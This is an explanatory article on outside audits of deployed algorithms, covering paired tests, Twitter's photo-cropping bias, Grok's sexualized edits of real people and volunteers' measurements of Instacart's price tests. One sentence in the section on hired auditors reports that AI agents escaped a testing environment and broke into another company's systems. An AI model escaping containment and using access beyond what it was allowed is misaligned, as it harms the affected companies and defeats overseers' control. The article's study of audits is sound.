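# AI Agents and Ordinary Users as Auditors of Deployed Algorithms

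## What an outside audit of an algorithm is

An algorithm audit is a systematic test for harmful, unfair or undisclosed behavior in an algorithm. Companies use algorithms to set prices, rank posts, place advertisements and answer questions, and they seldom let anyone else read the code. An outside auditor is anyone who tests such a system without being employed, paid or invited by the company that runs it. Outside auditors include university researchers, journalists, consumer groups and ordinary users.

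Travel agents did something like an outside audit before the web existed. They booked flights with many airlines on SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines, whose employees had learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen. Agents and rival airlines noticed that this flight was often one of American's own, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the airline's president then told Congress that favoring its own flights was the point of building the system, and that in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

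### The paired test

The standard way to prove a pattern, rather than just notice it, comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial bias in housing. In the classic design, two testers who match in everything but race apply for the same home or job, and researchers compare how they fare. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that these studies often began as joint work between researchers and the communities concerned. The studies' technical weakness was that no two people match in everything but race, and testers who know the purpose of a study may act on what they expect to find.

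Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used invented résumés instead of human testers. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers got four, two with stronger credentials and two with weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

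Résumés with white-sounding names such as Emily drew a callback 9.65 percent of the time (about one in ten), and those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha 6.45 percent (about one in fifteen). Better credentials raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.5 to 10.8 percent. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

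The economists assigned the names at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under one name and sometimes under the other, and nothing else differed systematically between the two groups. They could therefore attribute the gap in callbacks to the names without knowing how any employer decided, but they could not say why employers behaved this way. They found little evidence that the names signaled social class rather than race, and concluded that existing economic models of discrimination explained their full results poorly. They also acknowledged that they had measured callbacks, not job offers.

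In the same study, employers treated the two groups alike for 88 percent of the advertisements, mostly because they called nobody back. They favored white-sounding names for 8.4 percent and Black-sounding names for 3.5 percent. Someone who tested a single employer would probably have seen no difference, and might have seen the opposite of the overall pattern.

### Black-box access

The same logic works when a program makes the decision. An auditor has black-box access when they can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its code, its internal numbers or its logs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that anyone who types a query into Google Search has this kind of access. The auditor changes one input, keeps the others fixed and compares the outputs over many trials. If the outputs differ by more than chance allows, the auditor can conclude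 that the changed input caused the difference, without seeing the code.

Auditors also measure a second kind of gap, and it is easy to confuse the two. Write $f(x)$ for the system's output for person $x$, and let $a$ be 1 or 0 according to that person's group. The demographic parity gap is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|,$$

the difference between the average outputs for the two groups as they actually are. Members of the groups may differ in income or address as well, so the gap can be large even if the system never reads $a$. A paired test flips $a$ and holds the rest of $x$ still. A pricing algorithm that ignores race but charges more in certain postcodes could pass the paired test and still show a wide gap.

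Neither measurement shows what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, both of which Cen and Alur list among the blind spots of black-box audits. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that tests of outputs show how a system behaves, but not why. If two shoppers see different prices, the reason might be a deliberate rule, a random experiment or a pattern that a model picked up from past sales.

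Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) stress its limits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure the trade-off by simulating audits of small programs they had trained. More queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view into the program when estimating a demographic parity gap, but the deeper view was decisive for catching a developer who passes off false outputs as real. The programs were much smaller than commercial systems, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry over. Still, the result suggests that outsiders are better placed to measure unequal treatment than to tell whether a company is manipulating the audit.

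### The systems, and why auditors test them after release

Three kinds of system come up repeatedly in the cases that follow.

A recommendation feed is a list of posts or videos that an algorithm selects and orders for each user, whereas a chronological feed puts the newest first. On X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one, and combines the predictions into a score. It also filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements.

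A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers, and an auditor has to ask it more than once.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent can conduct an audit or be the subject of one.

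Companies test their algorithms before release, but some faults appear only in use. Because apps personalize what each person sees, a fault may reach some users and never show up on a tester's screen. Systems also change without notice. Bekavac and Mayer found that X sets many values while the system is running and can set them differently for different experimental groups, so an audit describes the system only as it was during the test.

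People can also use an algorithm in ways its designers didn't plan. In 2012 YouTube let people mark a video as a "response" to another, a feature its engineers had meant to encourage conversation. Marking a video this way presumably made YouTube's algorithm more likely to recommend it to viewers of the original. To earn advertising money, a group of women began uploading videos whose preview images showed their cleavage and marking them as responses to popular clips on topical subjects. Sandvig and colleagues reason that a recommender manipulated this way would suggest such videos to people interested in politics, though they concede that nobody had studied the actual effect.

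### Five ways to run an audit

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, and most later work uses one of them or a mixture.

1. In a code audit, researchers read the program. The company has to release it first, and reading it takes scarce expertise: X's published code runs to roughly 615,000 lines. Researchers can trace the logic as closely as they like, but code without its live data and settings is a poor guide to what users see. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in X's release, all with a default value of zero; the real values are not in it.
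2. In a survey of users, researchers ask people what a platform showed them. Recruiting a varied enough sample is expensive, and researchers control nothing about what each person sees. The experiences are real but people misremember them. Browser extensions that record the page get around faulty memory, and researchers call the result data donation.
3. In a scraping audit, a script sends requests to a site and saves the replies. This is cheap, and the auditor decides what to request. But a script may ask for things no user would, at a speed no user could manage, so its results can differ from what people see.
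4. In a sock puppet audit, researchers run accounts that pose as ordinary users. This is the closest relative of the résumé experiment and gives the most control, since two accounts can be identical except for one trait. Software keeps the cost per account low. Realism depends on how convincingly the puppets behave, and some researchers now let a language model make an account's choices, an arrangement known as a persona agent.
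5. In a crowdsourced audit, many people run the same test and send in what they see. Paid testers cost money, though volunteers may do it for nothing. Researchers control the instructions but not how carefully people follow them. Real people on real accounts make this the most lifelike of the designs that intervene in the system.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising method, partly because of American law on unauthorized computer access. They believed the law threatened researchers who used a script to imitate users, but probably not those who paid people to carry out the same steps, a distinction they admitted sounds absurd. They saw a forerunner of crowdsourced audits in BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel company Priceline pooled their hotel bids. By comparing notes, these customers came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed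 as advice was false. Researchers now call this everyday auditing, in which users find and test a system's faults while using it.

### Outside auditors and hired ones

Companies also pay for audits, and sources define "external" auditors differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organization hires them and "third-party" if it does not. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts researchers and civil-society groups as external too. Who pays matters in practice, because the "independent" audits that laws require are often hired ones. Cen and Alur cite two examples, New York City's rule on automated hiring tools and the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

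A hired auditor may see code and internal documents that outsiders can't, but the company has a say in the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standardized contracts, to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit work. Companies can have leverage over auditors besides payment. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation that took place after AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

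Outside auditors choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they see less of the system than internal auditors do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns that researchers who probe AI models also risk losing access or receiving legal threats, and X has sued a group that studied its platform.

### What auditors have studied

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of algorithms in public use. Of these, 25 examined search engines, 12 advertising systems, 8 recommendation systems, 5 pricing and 5 computer vision. Thirty of the 62 involved Google. Bandy found only one audit of discrimination in recommendations, one of discrimination in language processing, and little work of any kind on Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn. Bandy also warns that an auditor who looks long enough can almost always find some measure that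 suggests unfairness, and recommends using a baseline that convincingly answers the question "compared to what?"

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to the end of 2024 using a slightly narrower rule, including only studies of systems people can use directly. They found 176 studies. Search had 78, and recommendation had grown to 55. Online shopping still had only 10. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, had 13, probably an undercount because many researchers who test chatbots do not call their work auditing. A hundred of the studies covered the United States, and 132 covered content in English. None focused on Hindi, which has some 609 million speakers.

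## How users found a fault in Twitter's photo cropping

In September 2020, a researcher named Colin Madland posted on Twitter that Zoom's video-calling software had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face and had erased the colleague from the picture. Madland attached a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin.

Twitter cropped photos automatically to keep previews a consistent size. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that the company had done this since 2018 with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. The model was trained on recordings of human eye movements. It scored each point on a grid over the photo, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. When a very wide or tall picture showed two people, the crop often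 had room for only one of them.

Madland swapped the two halves of the screenshot and posted it again, and the preview still showed Madland. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what happened next from the tweets. One user made a long picture with Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the algorithm might be favoring McConnell's red tie, so in the next test Obama wore the red tie and McConnell the blue one. The preview showed McConnell again. Other people varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and a few tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined the discussion and explained that the cropping did not use facial recognition.

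### What Twitter measured

Twitter had tested the model before releasing it. According to the company's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff combined two faces in one image, recorded which face held the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female. They found no racial or gender bias. Twitter admitted that it should have published the method at the time, and promised a more rigorous test.

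Two hundred trials is not many for this purpose. If the model has no preference, each group should win about half the time, and with $n$ random pairs, 95 percent of results will fall within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}$$

of one half. That margin is 7 percentage points for 200 pairs and 1 point for 10,000. A test of 200 pairs would therefore usually miss a model that favored one group 54 to 46.

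Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran the larger test for the company, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They sorted labeled photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and noted which one the model selected. They did this 10,000 times per pairing.

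The cropping algorithm favored women over men in 58 percent of comparisons and white people over Black people in 54 percent. It favored white women over Black women in 57 percent and white men over Black men in 52 percent, so the racial gap was wider among women. The widest gap the researchers singled out was between white women and Black men, at 63.5 to 36.5 percent.

Yee and colleagues could not say for certain what caused the gaps. When they scored each photo alone, before joining it to another, the preference for white men turned into a preference for Black men and the preference for white women shrank, but the gender gap hardly changed. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more. This explanation fits a Twitter user's experiment of 92 trials with faces on plain white backgrounds, in which the model favored Black faces. Yee and colleagues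 call the explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the result.

### Where the viral examples misled

Users were right that the model favored white faces on average, but the viral pictures made the preference look nearly absolute. In random pairs of a white and a Black face, the model would have chosen the white face 54% of the time and the Black face 46%. People had little reason to share pairs that showed no preference.

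Repeating the test with the same two faces added less evidence than it seemed to. The software always used the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score was enough to remove one person from the preview every time. Moving McConnell to the other end of the picture, or changing his tie, ruled out position and the tie as explanations, but the test still compared only one photo of McConnell with one photo of Obama.

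Some users posted examples in which the crop favored men over women, but Twitter found that it favored women, and that this gap was twice as large as the racial gap.

Twitter's averages could also be misleading. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane repeated the comparison from outside the company, using the tall, narrow format of the Obama and McConnell picture. They chose standardized portraits with similar lighting and neutral expressions, and made 500 random images for each pairing. The gaps were much larger than in Twitter's study.

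| Comparison | Yee and colleagues, celebrity photos side by side | Prabhu and colleagues, portraits in the viral format |
|---|---|---|
| White men chosen over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women chosen over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White women chosen over Black men | 64% | 90% |

Users who copied the viral format probably saw a stronger bias than Twitter's headline figures suggest. But Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating their own percentages as fixed properties of the model. The results could change greatly with the image's shape, lighting or background, and they worry that it would be easy to pick conditions that supported almost any conclusion.

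The two studies also differed on a second complaint, that the crop sometimes showed a woman's body and cut off her head. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each gender and found that at most three per hundred were cropped away from the head, usually because of a detail such as the number on a sports jersey. Prabhu and colleagues started from the photos that users had complained about, which were mostly full-length pictures of women on red carpets, in front of walls covered in logos. Of 336 such photos, Twitter's model cropped 138, or 41 percent, to the body. The model was often responding to a logo or an accessory, which suggests the same mechanism as in the other study. The rates differed because one study sampled celebrities in general and the other sampled the situation in which users had noticed the fault.

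### The withdrawal and the bounty

Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and in May released them to everyone using its phone apps, for photos of standard proportions. Its researchers had argued that equalizing the percentages would not be enough, because a crop can change what a picture means and the person who posted it had no say. Twitter agreed that cropping was "a decision best made by people".

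That summer the company published the model's code and offered prizes for finding more faults in it. It modeled the contest on bug bounties, in which software firms pay outsiders who report security holes. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, who generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to raise their saliency scores. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian wins $3,500 for finding algorithmic bias in Twitter's photo-cropping system* reports that the changes that raised the scores made faces look slimmer and younger, with lighter or warmer skin, smoother texture and stereotypically feminine features. His method is close to a paired test, since each altered face is compared with its original.

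Other entrants found faults that had never gone viral. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked people with white hair out of a group, and the third showed that it favored English over Arabic script in memes. Another prizewinner showed that it favored emojis with lighter skin.

### Everyday auditing

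Shen and colleagues treat the cropping case as an example of everyday auditing. They gathered 15 such cases and studied four closely: two complaints about Twitter's crop, one about the review site Yelp and one about the hotel site Booking.com. They describe four stages of an audit, though an audit can return to an earlier stage or stop at any point.

In the first stage, initiation, someone runs into a fault, usually by accident. People are more likely to notice a fault if they are already thinking about the subject, as Madland was. Sometimes many people notice at once. From about 2011, for example, small business owners across the United States suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews after they turned down a sales call about advertising.

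The second stage is raising awareness, which depends heavily on the platform's design. Yelp had discussion forums where owners could compare experiences. Booking.com had nothing similar, so guests who discovered that giving a hotel the lowest mark in every category still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10 could warn others only in the text of their reviews.

People then form hypotheses and test them. On Yelp's forums, some users proposed a more innocent explanation, that the filter hid reviews by people who had few friends on the site or no profile picture. Reviewers visited businesses and left reviews to see whether the reviews would appear. Guests on Booking.com, mostly working alone, tried different combinations of ratings.

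The last stage is remediation, which may mean press coverage, a lawsuit or a change to the product. The business owners on Yelp got a lot of publicity and went to court, but they never proved their theory and the lawsuits failed. Shen and colleagues count almost 700 lawsuits, although the news article they cite refers in its title to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Booking.com guests had proof but attracted little notice. The site later lowered its minimum score to 1, probably as an indirect result. In these two cases, attention depended more on whether people could organize, and perhaps on how much money they stood to lose, than on the strength of the evidence.

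Users sometimes try to fix an algorithm's faults themselves. When people on TikTok concluded that its feed was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ users and people of color, some watched and commented on those videos to get the feed to show them to more people.

The 15 cases can't show how often everyday audits succeed. The researchers started with well-known examples and then searched news sites and social media for more, which tends to miss complaints that drew no attention. They describe the work as highly exploratory.

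### How people look for faults

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues observed the process directly in a study of 23 people with varied backgrounds (*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 2022). Each person spent about an hour searching Google Images for harmful bias while thinking aloud. For the next two weeks, they kept a diary of anything suspicious they found online. Finally, some met in groups of three to five to discuss a selection of the reports.

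The diaries produced 160 reports. Participants came across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by looking for them. The reports varied in quality. Of the 160, 84 gave some reason to think an algorithm was involved and 126 explained why the behavior was harmful, but only 77 did both.

People mostly chose searches based on their own experience. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to return mostly men. Another participant tried "maid" after remembering the Black maids in the film *The Help*, and a third searched for "gamer" because of conversations with a partner who played video games. Participants judged results by comparing searches, such as "good neighborhood" with "bad neighborhood".

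This makes users good at finding faults that a company's engineers would not think of, but it also makes them unreliable judges. One participant thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others who ran the same search complained that the results showed hardly any diversity. Some people searched for a term because they expected bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still concluded they had been right. DeVos and colleagues suggest this was confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

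Discussion helped with some of this. One group looked at a report that YouTube kept recommending videos about game design aimed at men. They wanted to know the person's age, gender and previous searches, and whether personalized advertising was switched on. These were the right questions, because each of these factors could also explain what the person saw, but the group had no way to answer them.

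### Tools that give users more structure

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel for people who suspect a problem with a system but can't test it at scale. They tried it on Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity so that websites can filter them. An auditor first rates a small sample of comments. A model compares these ratings with many other people's and uses the overlap to predict how the auditor would rate the rest of the dataset. Film recommendation services use the same technique to predict what a viewer will like. The auditor can then choose a topic, see where Perspective's scores differ from the auditor's predicted ratings, and read those comments.

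Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel and found problems that experts had already documented, along with some that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the groups they target had reclaimed. IndieLabel can predict the auditor's opinion wrongly, so an apparent disagreement may not be real, and the auditor still has to check the examples by hand.

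WeAudit (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users test image generators. Users look at examples of earlier findings, enter two prompts and compare the resulting pictures side by side. They then fill in a structured report about what is harmful and for whom, and discuss it with other users. In a three-week trial, these steps helped people notice harms and think them through. Developers who saw the reports said they could act on them. Other researchers have tried using AI to help user auditors.

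### Grok's edits of real people

Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that take a comparison to show from those that a single instance is enough to show. When Google Photos labeled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody had to show that the error happened more often to Black people than to others.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced many faults of this second kind around the start of 2026. X had just made it easy to edit any posted image with Grok. People began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Women who found altered pictures of themselves shared what had happened, and because the requests were also public, anyone could see how Grok responded.

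Individual posts could show that Grok did this, but not how often. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued over earlier research, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not analyze the requests that produced the images, so its total does not show how many were edits of real people's photographs made without consent.

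xAI, the company behind Grok, first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026 it said that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily cut off access to Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month.

### Objections to relying on users

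A user's anecdote is enough to show that something is wrong when the fault is like Grok's, but for a fault like the one in Twitter's cropping, it is only a reason to run a proper test. The Twitter case suggests that anecdotes are useful for this purpose, since users' posts led the company to find a gap that its own check had missed. Volunteer audits, in which organizers give everyone the same task, are one way to move from anecdotes to proper tests.

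Uneven public attention is harder to fix. In January 2019, more than a year before the Madland tweet, a Twitter user pointed out that the crop had cut off the heads of two women in a news site's picture while leaving two men's heads intact. Hardly anyone joined in. The people who started the two audits had similarly large followings, so reach alone doesn't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues wonder whether the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 had made people more alert to racial bias, or whether the racial test spread because it was easy to copy and vary, but they leave the question open. Either way, a company that waits for complaints to go viral will hear about some groups' problems long before others'. The bounty partly corrected this by revealing problems with how the crop treated white hair and Arabic script, which had not been part of the original outcry.

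In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril also objects to how little the bounty paid. Twitter presented the contest as a way to reward people who had historically done this work for free, but it received more than 30 entries and divided $7,000 among five winners, leaving about 25 entrants with nothing. A member of Twitter's ethics team said the company would have needed a year to find the same problems. Kayser-Bril estimates that the prize money equals about two weeks' wages for a software engineer, and puts the average reward for a security bug at over $10,000. Kayser-Bril thinks companies will not pay properly until regulators give them a reason to, since the people harmed by a biased algorithm are seldom its paying customers.

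The people best placed to notice a harm are often the ones it hurts, and money would not change that. Some participants in the diary study said they blocked offensive results or changed their search terms, which spares the user but leaves no report. The women who documented Grok's edits had to look at sexualized pictures of themselves to do it. Software can do much of the counting afterwards, but a person usually has to find the first examples.

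## How volunteers measured Instacart's price tests

A price test is harder for users to notice than a badly cropped photo preview on Twitter. A shopper who sees a dozen eggs at $4.79 cannot tell that someone else, viewing the same store at the same moment, sees them at $3.99. Shoppers have to compare screens to find the difference. In September 2025, three American organizations got several hundred volunteers to do this on the grocery platform Instacart. The organizers were Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank; Consumer Reports, a consumer group; and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization.

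Instacart takes online orders for groceries from other companies' stores. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the report on the volunteers' tests, Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1 to 3 percent and that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". The organizers therefore had good reason to expect price tests but did not know how many products the tests covered or how much the prices differed.

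### One basket, one moment

The organizers ran five tests, each on a different store. Two were Targets, in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio, and three were Safeways, one in Seattle and two in Washington, D.C. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, opened Instacart and entered the address of the store being tested. Researchers helped them add the same 18 to 20 products to their carts. At the end, the volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. For the fifth test, people met in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington Safeways and did the same on their own devices. The results looked just like those from the video calls.

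Grocery prices differ for many ordinary reasons. Sales end, branches of the same chain charge different amounts, and delivery can add to the cost. Someone who finds eggs at $4.59 on Monday and $4.79 on Tuesday can't tell whether a price test caused the difference. The volunteers in each test looked at the same products in the same store at the same time, so none of these reasons could explain why two of them saw different prices.

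A total of 437 people submitted prices, but the researchers could use only 193 of the submissions. Some volunteers had left out products or picked the wrong size, and some had shopped at the wrong store, such as a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul. Keeping these errors could have created false price differences. For example, a large box of Cheerios recorded as a small one would look like a second price for the small box.

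### What the screenshots showed

About 74 percent of the products had more than one price, and some had as many as five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest. The largest gap was 23 percent, at one Washington Safeway where the same box of corn flakes cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69.

The gaps were smaller for whole baskets, because a shopper who got a high price on one product often got a low price on another. The percentages below come from the basket totals in Groundwork Collaborative's report.

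| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (one store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (the other) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative reports an average gap of about 7 percent. The gaps in the table average slightly over 6 percent, perhaps because the report does not list every total.

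Shoppers also fell into groups. In Saint Paul, nearly all of them belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every product in the basket. Mistakes in the screenshots are unlikely to explain this pattern, because several people would have had to make the same set of mistakes.

The 74 percent figure applies only to these baskets in these five stores, not to everything sold on Instacart. The company said only 10 of its retail partners were running such tests. In November 2025, the organizers had 88 more volunteers check two products at 15 retailers, and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The retailers where they found no differences could have been testing other products.

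### How many shoppers it takes

A simple calculation shows how many volunteers a test like this needs. Suppose the software assigns a share $p$ of shoppers a second price at random. A group of $n$ volunteers will miss the difference only if all of them get the second price, which has probability $p^n$, or if none of them does, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that they see both prices is therefore

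$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

If one shopper in ten gets the second price, a group of 5 volunteers has a 41 percent chance of seeing both prices, and a group of 20 has an 88 percent chance. The online tests averaged about 45 usable submissions each, which gives a 99 percent chance. Volunteers in the conference room produced only 14, which gives a 77 percent chance.

The formula assumes there are exactly two prices, the software draws each shopper's price independently, and every volunteer has the same chance of getting the second price. It also assumes the volunteers look at the same time and record the prices correctly. If the software gave everyone in a city the same price, 45 volunteers from that city would be no better than one.

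Measuring the full size of a price gap takes more volunteers than detecting one. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of Wheat Thins cost $3.99 for 8 percent of the volunteers, $4.31 for another 8 percent, $4.69 for 22 percent and $4.89 for 62 percent. If these were the true shares, 5 shoppers would have a 91 percent chance of seeing at least two prices, but only a 34 percent chance of seeing both the lowest and the highest. With 20 shoppers, the chance of seeing both would rise to 81 percent. Small volunteer audits will therefore tend to understate the largest gap.

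### Random tests or personal prices

The screenshots prove that Instacart showed different people different prices for the same product at the same time, but not that it used personal data to decide who saw which price.

The researchers compared average prices by shoppers' age, race, gender and income, and then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of several traits at once. They also checked whether frequent Instacart users paid more than new ones. Any differences were small enough to be due to chance.

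This fits Instacart's account in its reply, *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*. The company described the experiments as short, randomized A/B tests, in which a business shows different versions of something to different people and compares how they respond. It said that it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store, and that neither it nor its retailers used personal information to set item prices.

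The evidence that prices were assigned at random is still limited. With 193 people spread over five stores, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They had no shopping histories from the Safeway tests, so they could check whether past use of Instacart mattered only at the two Targets. Some volunteers had opened an account just for the test, so the company would have known little about them. A test that paired accounts differing only in purchase history would be more informative.

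Instacart's denial also did not cover promotions. Instacart told the researchers that food brands advertising on the platform might use behavioral data to decide on discounts. The volunteers saw unexplained differences in how discounts appeared. At one Washington Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others.

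In *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, the economist Albrecht (2025) objects that press coverage treated a random experiment as if it were personal profiling. A seller may vary prices to learn how shoppers respond, to keep competitors guessing, or to follow supply and demand, as Uber does when a concert ends. Albrecht distinguishes these reasons from charging people according to what they will pay, and argues that the study found no evidence of the latter. That seems right as a reading of the data, but the test was too small to rule out such pricing.

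Albrecht goes further and argues that shoppers would do better with random prices than with a fixed price at the same average. Suppose someone buys $10-p$ boxes of cereal when the price is $p$ dollars. The shopper's benefit, what the boxes are worth to them minus what they pay, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10-p)^2$. At a steady $5, the benefit is $12.50. If the price is $4 half the time and $6 the other half, the benefit is $18 or $8, which averages $13. The shopper gains by buying more when cereal is cheap and less when it is expensive.

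The argument depends on the average price staying the same, but Instacart marketed Eversight as a way to increase profit margins. It also depends on each shopper sometimes getting the low price. A family that buys the same groceries every week and keeps getting the high price loses money. Albrecht acknowledges that people may dislike unpredictable prices and that the standard calculation ignores this.

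### The disputed $1,200

The most widely repeated number from the study was an annual cost of about $1,200 for a family of four. Instacart estimated that such a family spends $363 per person a month on groceries, or $17,424 a year in total, and Groundwork Collaborative took 7 percent of that.

Instacart called the $1,200 figure "completely wrong" and objected that the investigators had extrapolated from short tests to a whole year. The objection has some merit. The 7 percent appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so $1,200 is roughly the yearly difference between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. If the software assigned shoppers to new groups for each test, most families would get a mix of high and low totals, and their yearly bills would differ by much less. The organizers ran only one test per store, so they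 could not tell whether shoppers stayed in the same group.

The volunteers also could not tell what families would have paid without the experiments, because they had no record of prices from before the tests. The average price of those Wheat Thins was about $4.73, and most people saw $4.89. If $4.89 was the normal price, more than a third of shoppers got a discount, but if the normal price was lower, most shoppers paid extra. Instacart said it moved some prices up and others down.

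### The end of the tests, and new laws

The organizers published their findings on December 9, 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within two weeks, and Reuters reported an FTC investigation on December 17.

On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests. It had already stopped its tests at Target, where, unusually, Instacart set the markup instead of the retailer. From then on, it said, two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Two shoppers could still pay different amounts for the same product, though. Retailers could charge different prices at different branches, and Instacart told Consumer Reports that it would keep letting retailers and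 brands test promotions.

Legislators mostly restricted the use of personal data in pricing. Consumer Reports writes that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, championed a law on grocery pricing after the Instacart investigation. National Law Review's *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026) explains that the law, signed by Moore in April 2026 and in effect since October, limits how food retailers and delivery services may use personal data to set prices. According to Consumer Reports, consumer advocates say the law's exemptions make it unlikely to save Marylanders money on groceries. In July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country.

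New York's legislature also passed a broad ban, but as of November 19 the governor had not decided whether to sign it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). Business groups say the wording would outlaw some discounts for individual customers. The state attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this.

These measures might not have stopped what the volunteers found. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it says, it was not using personal data to set them. The study tested for pricing based on personal data and did not find it, but still helped create support for laws against it.

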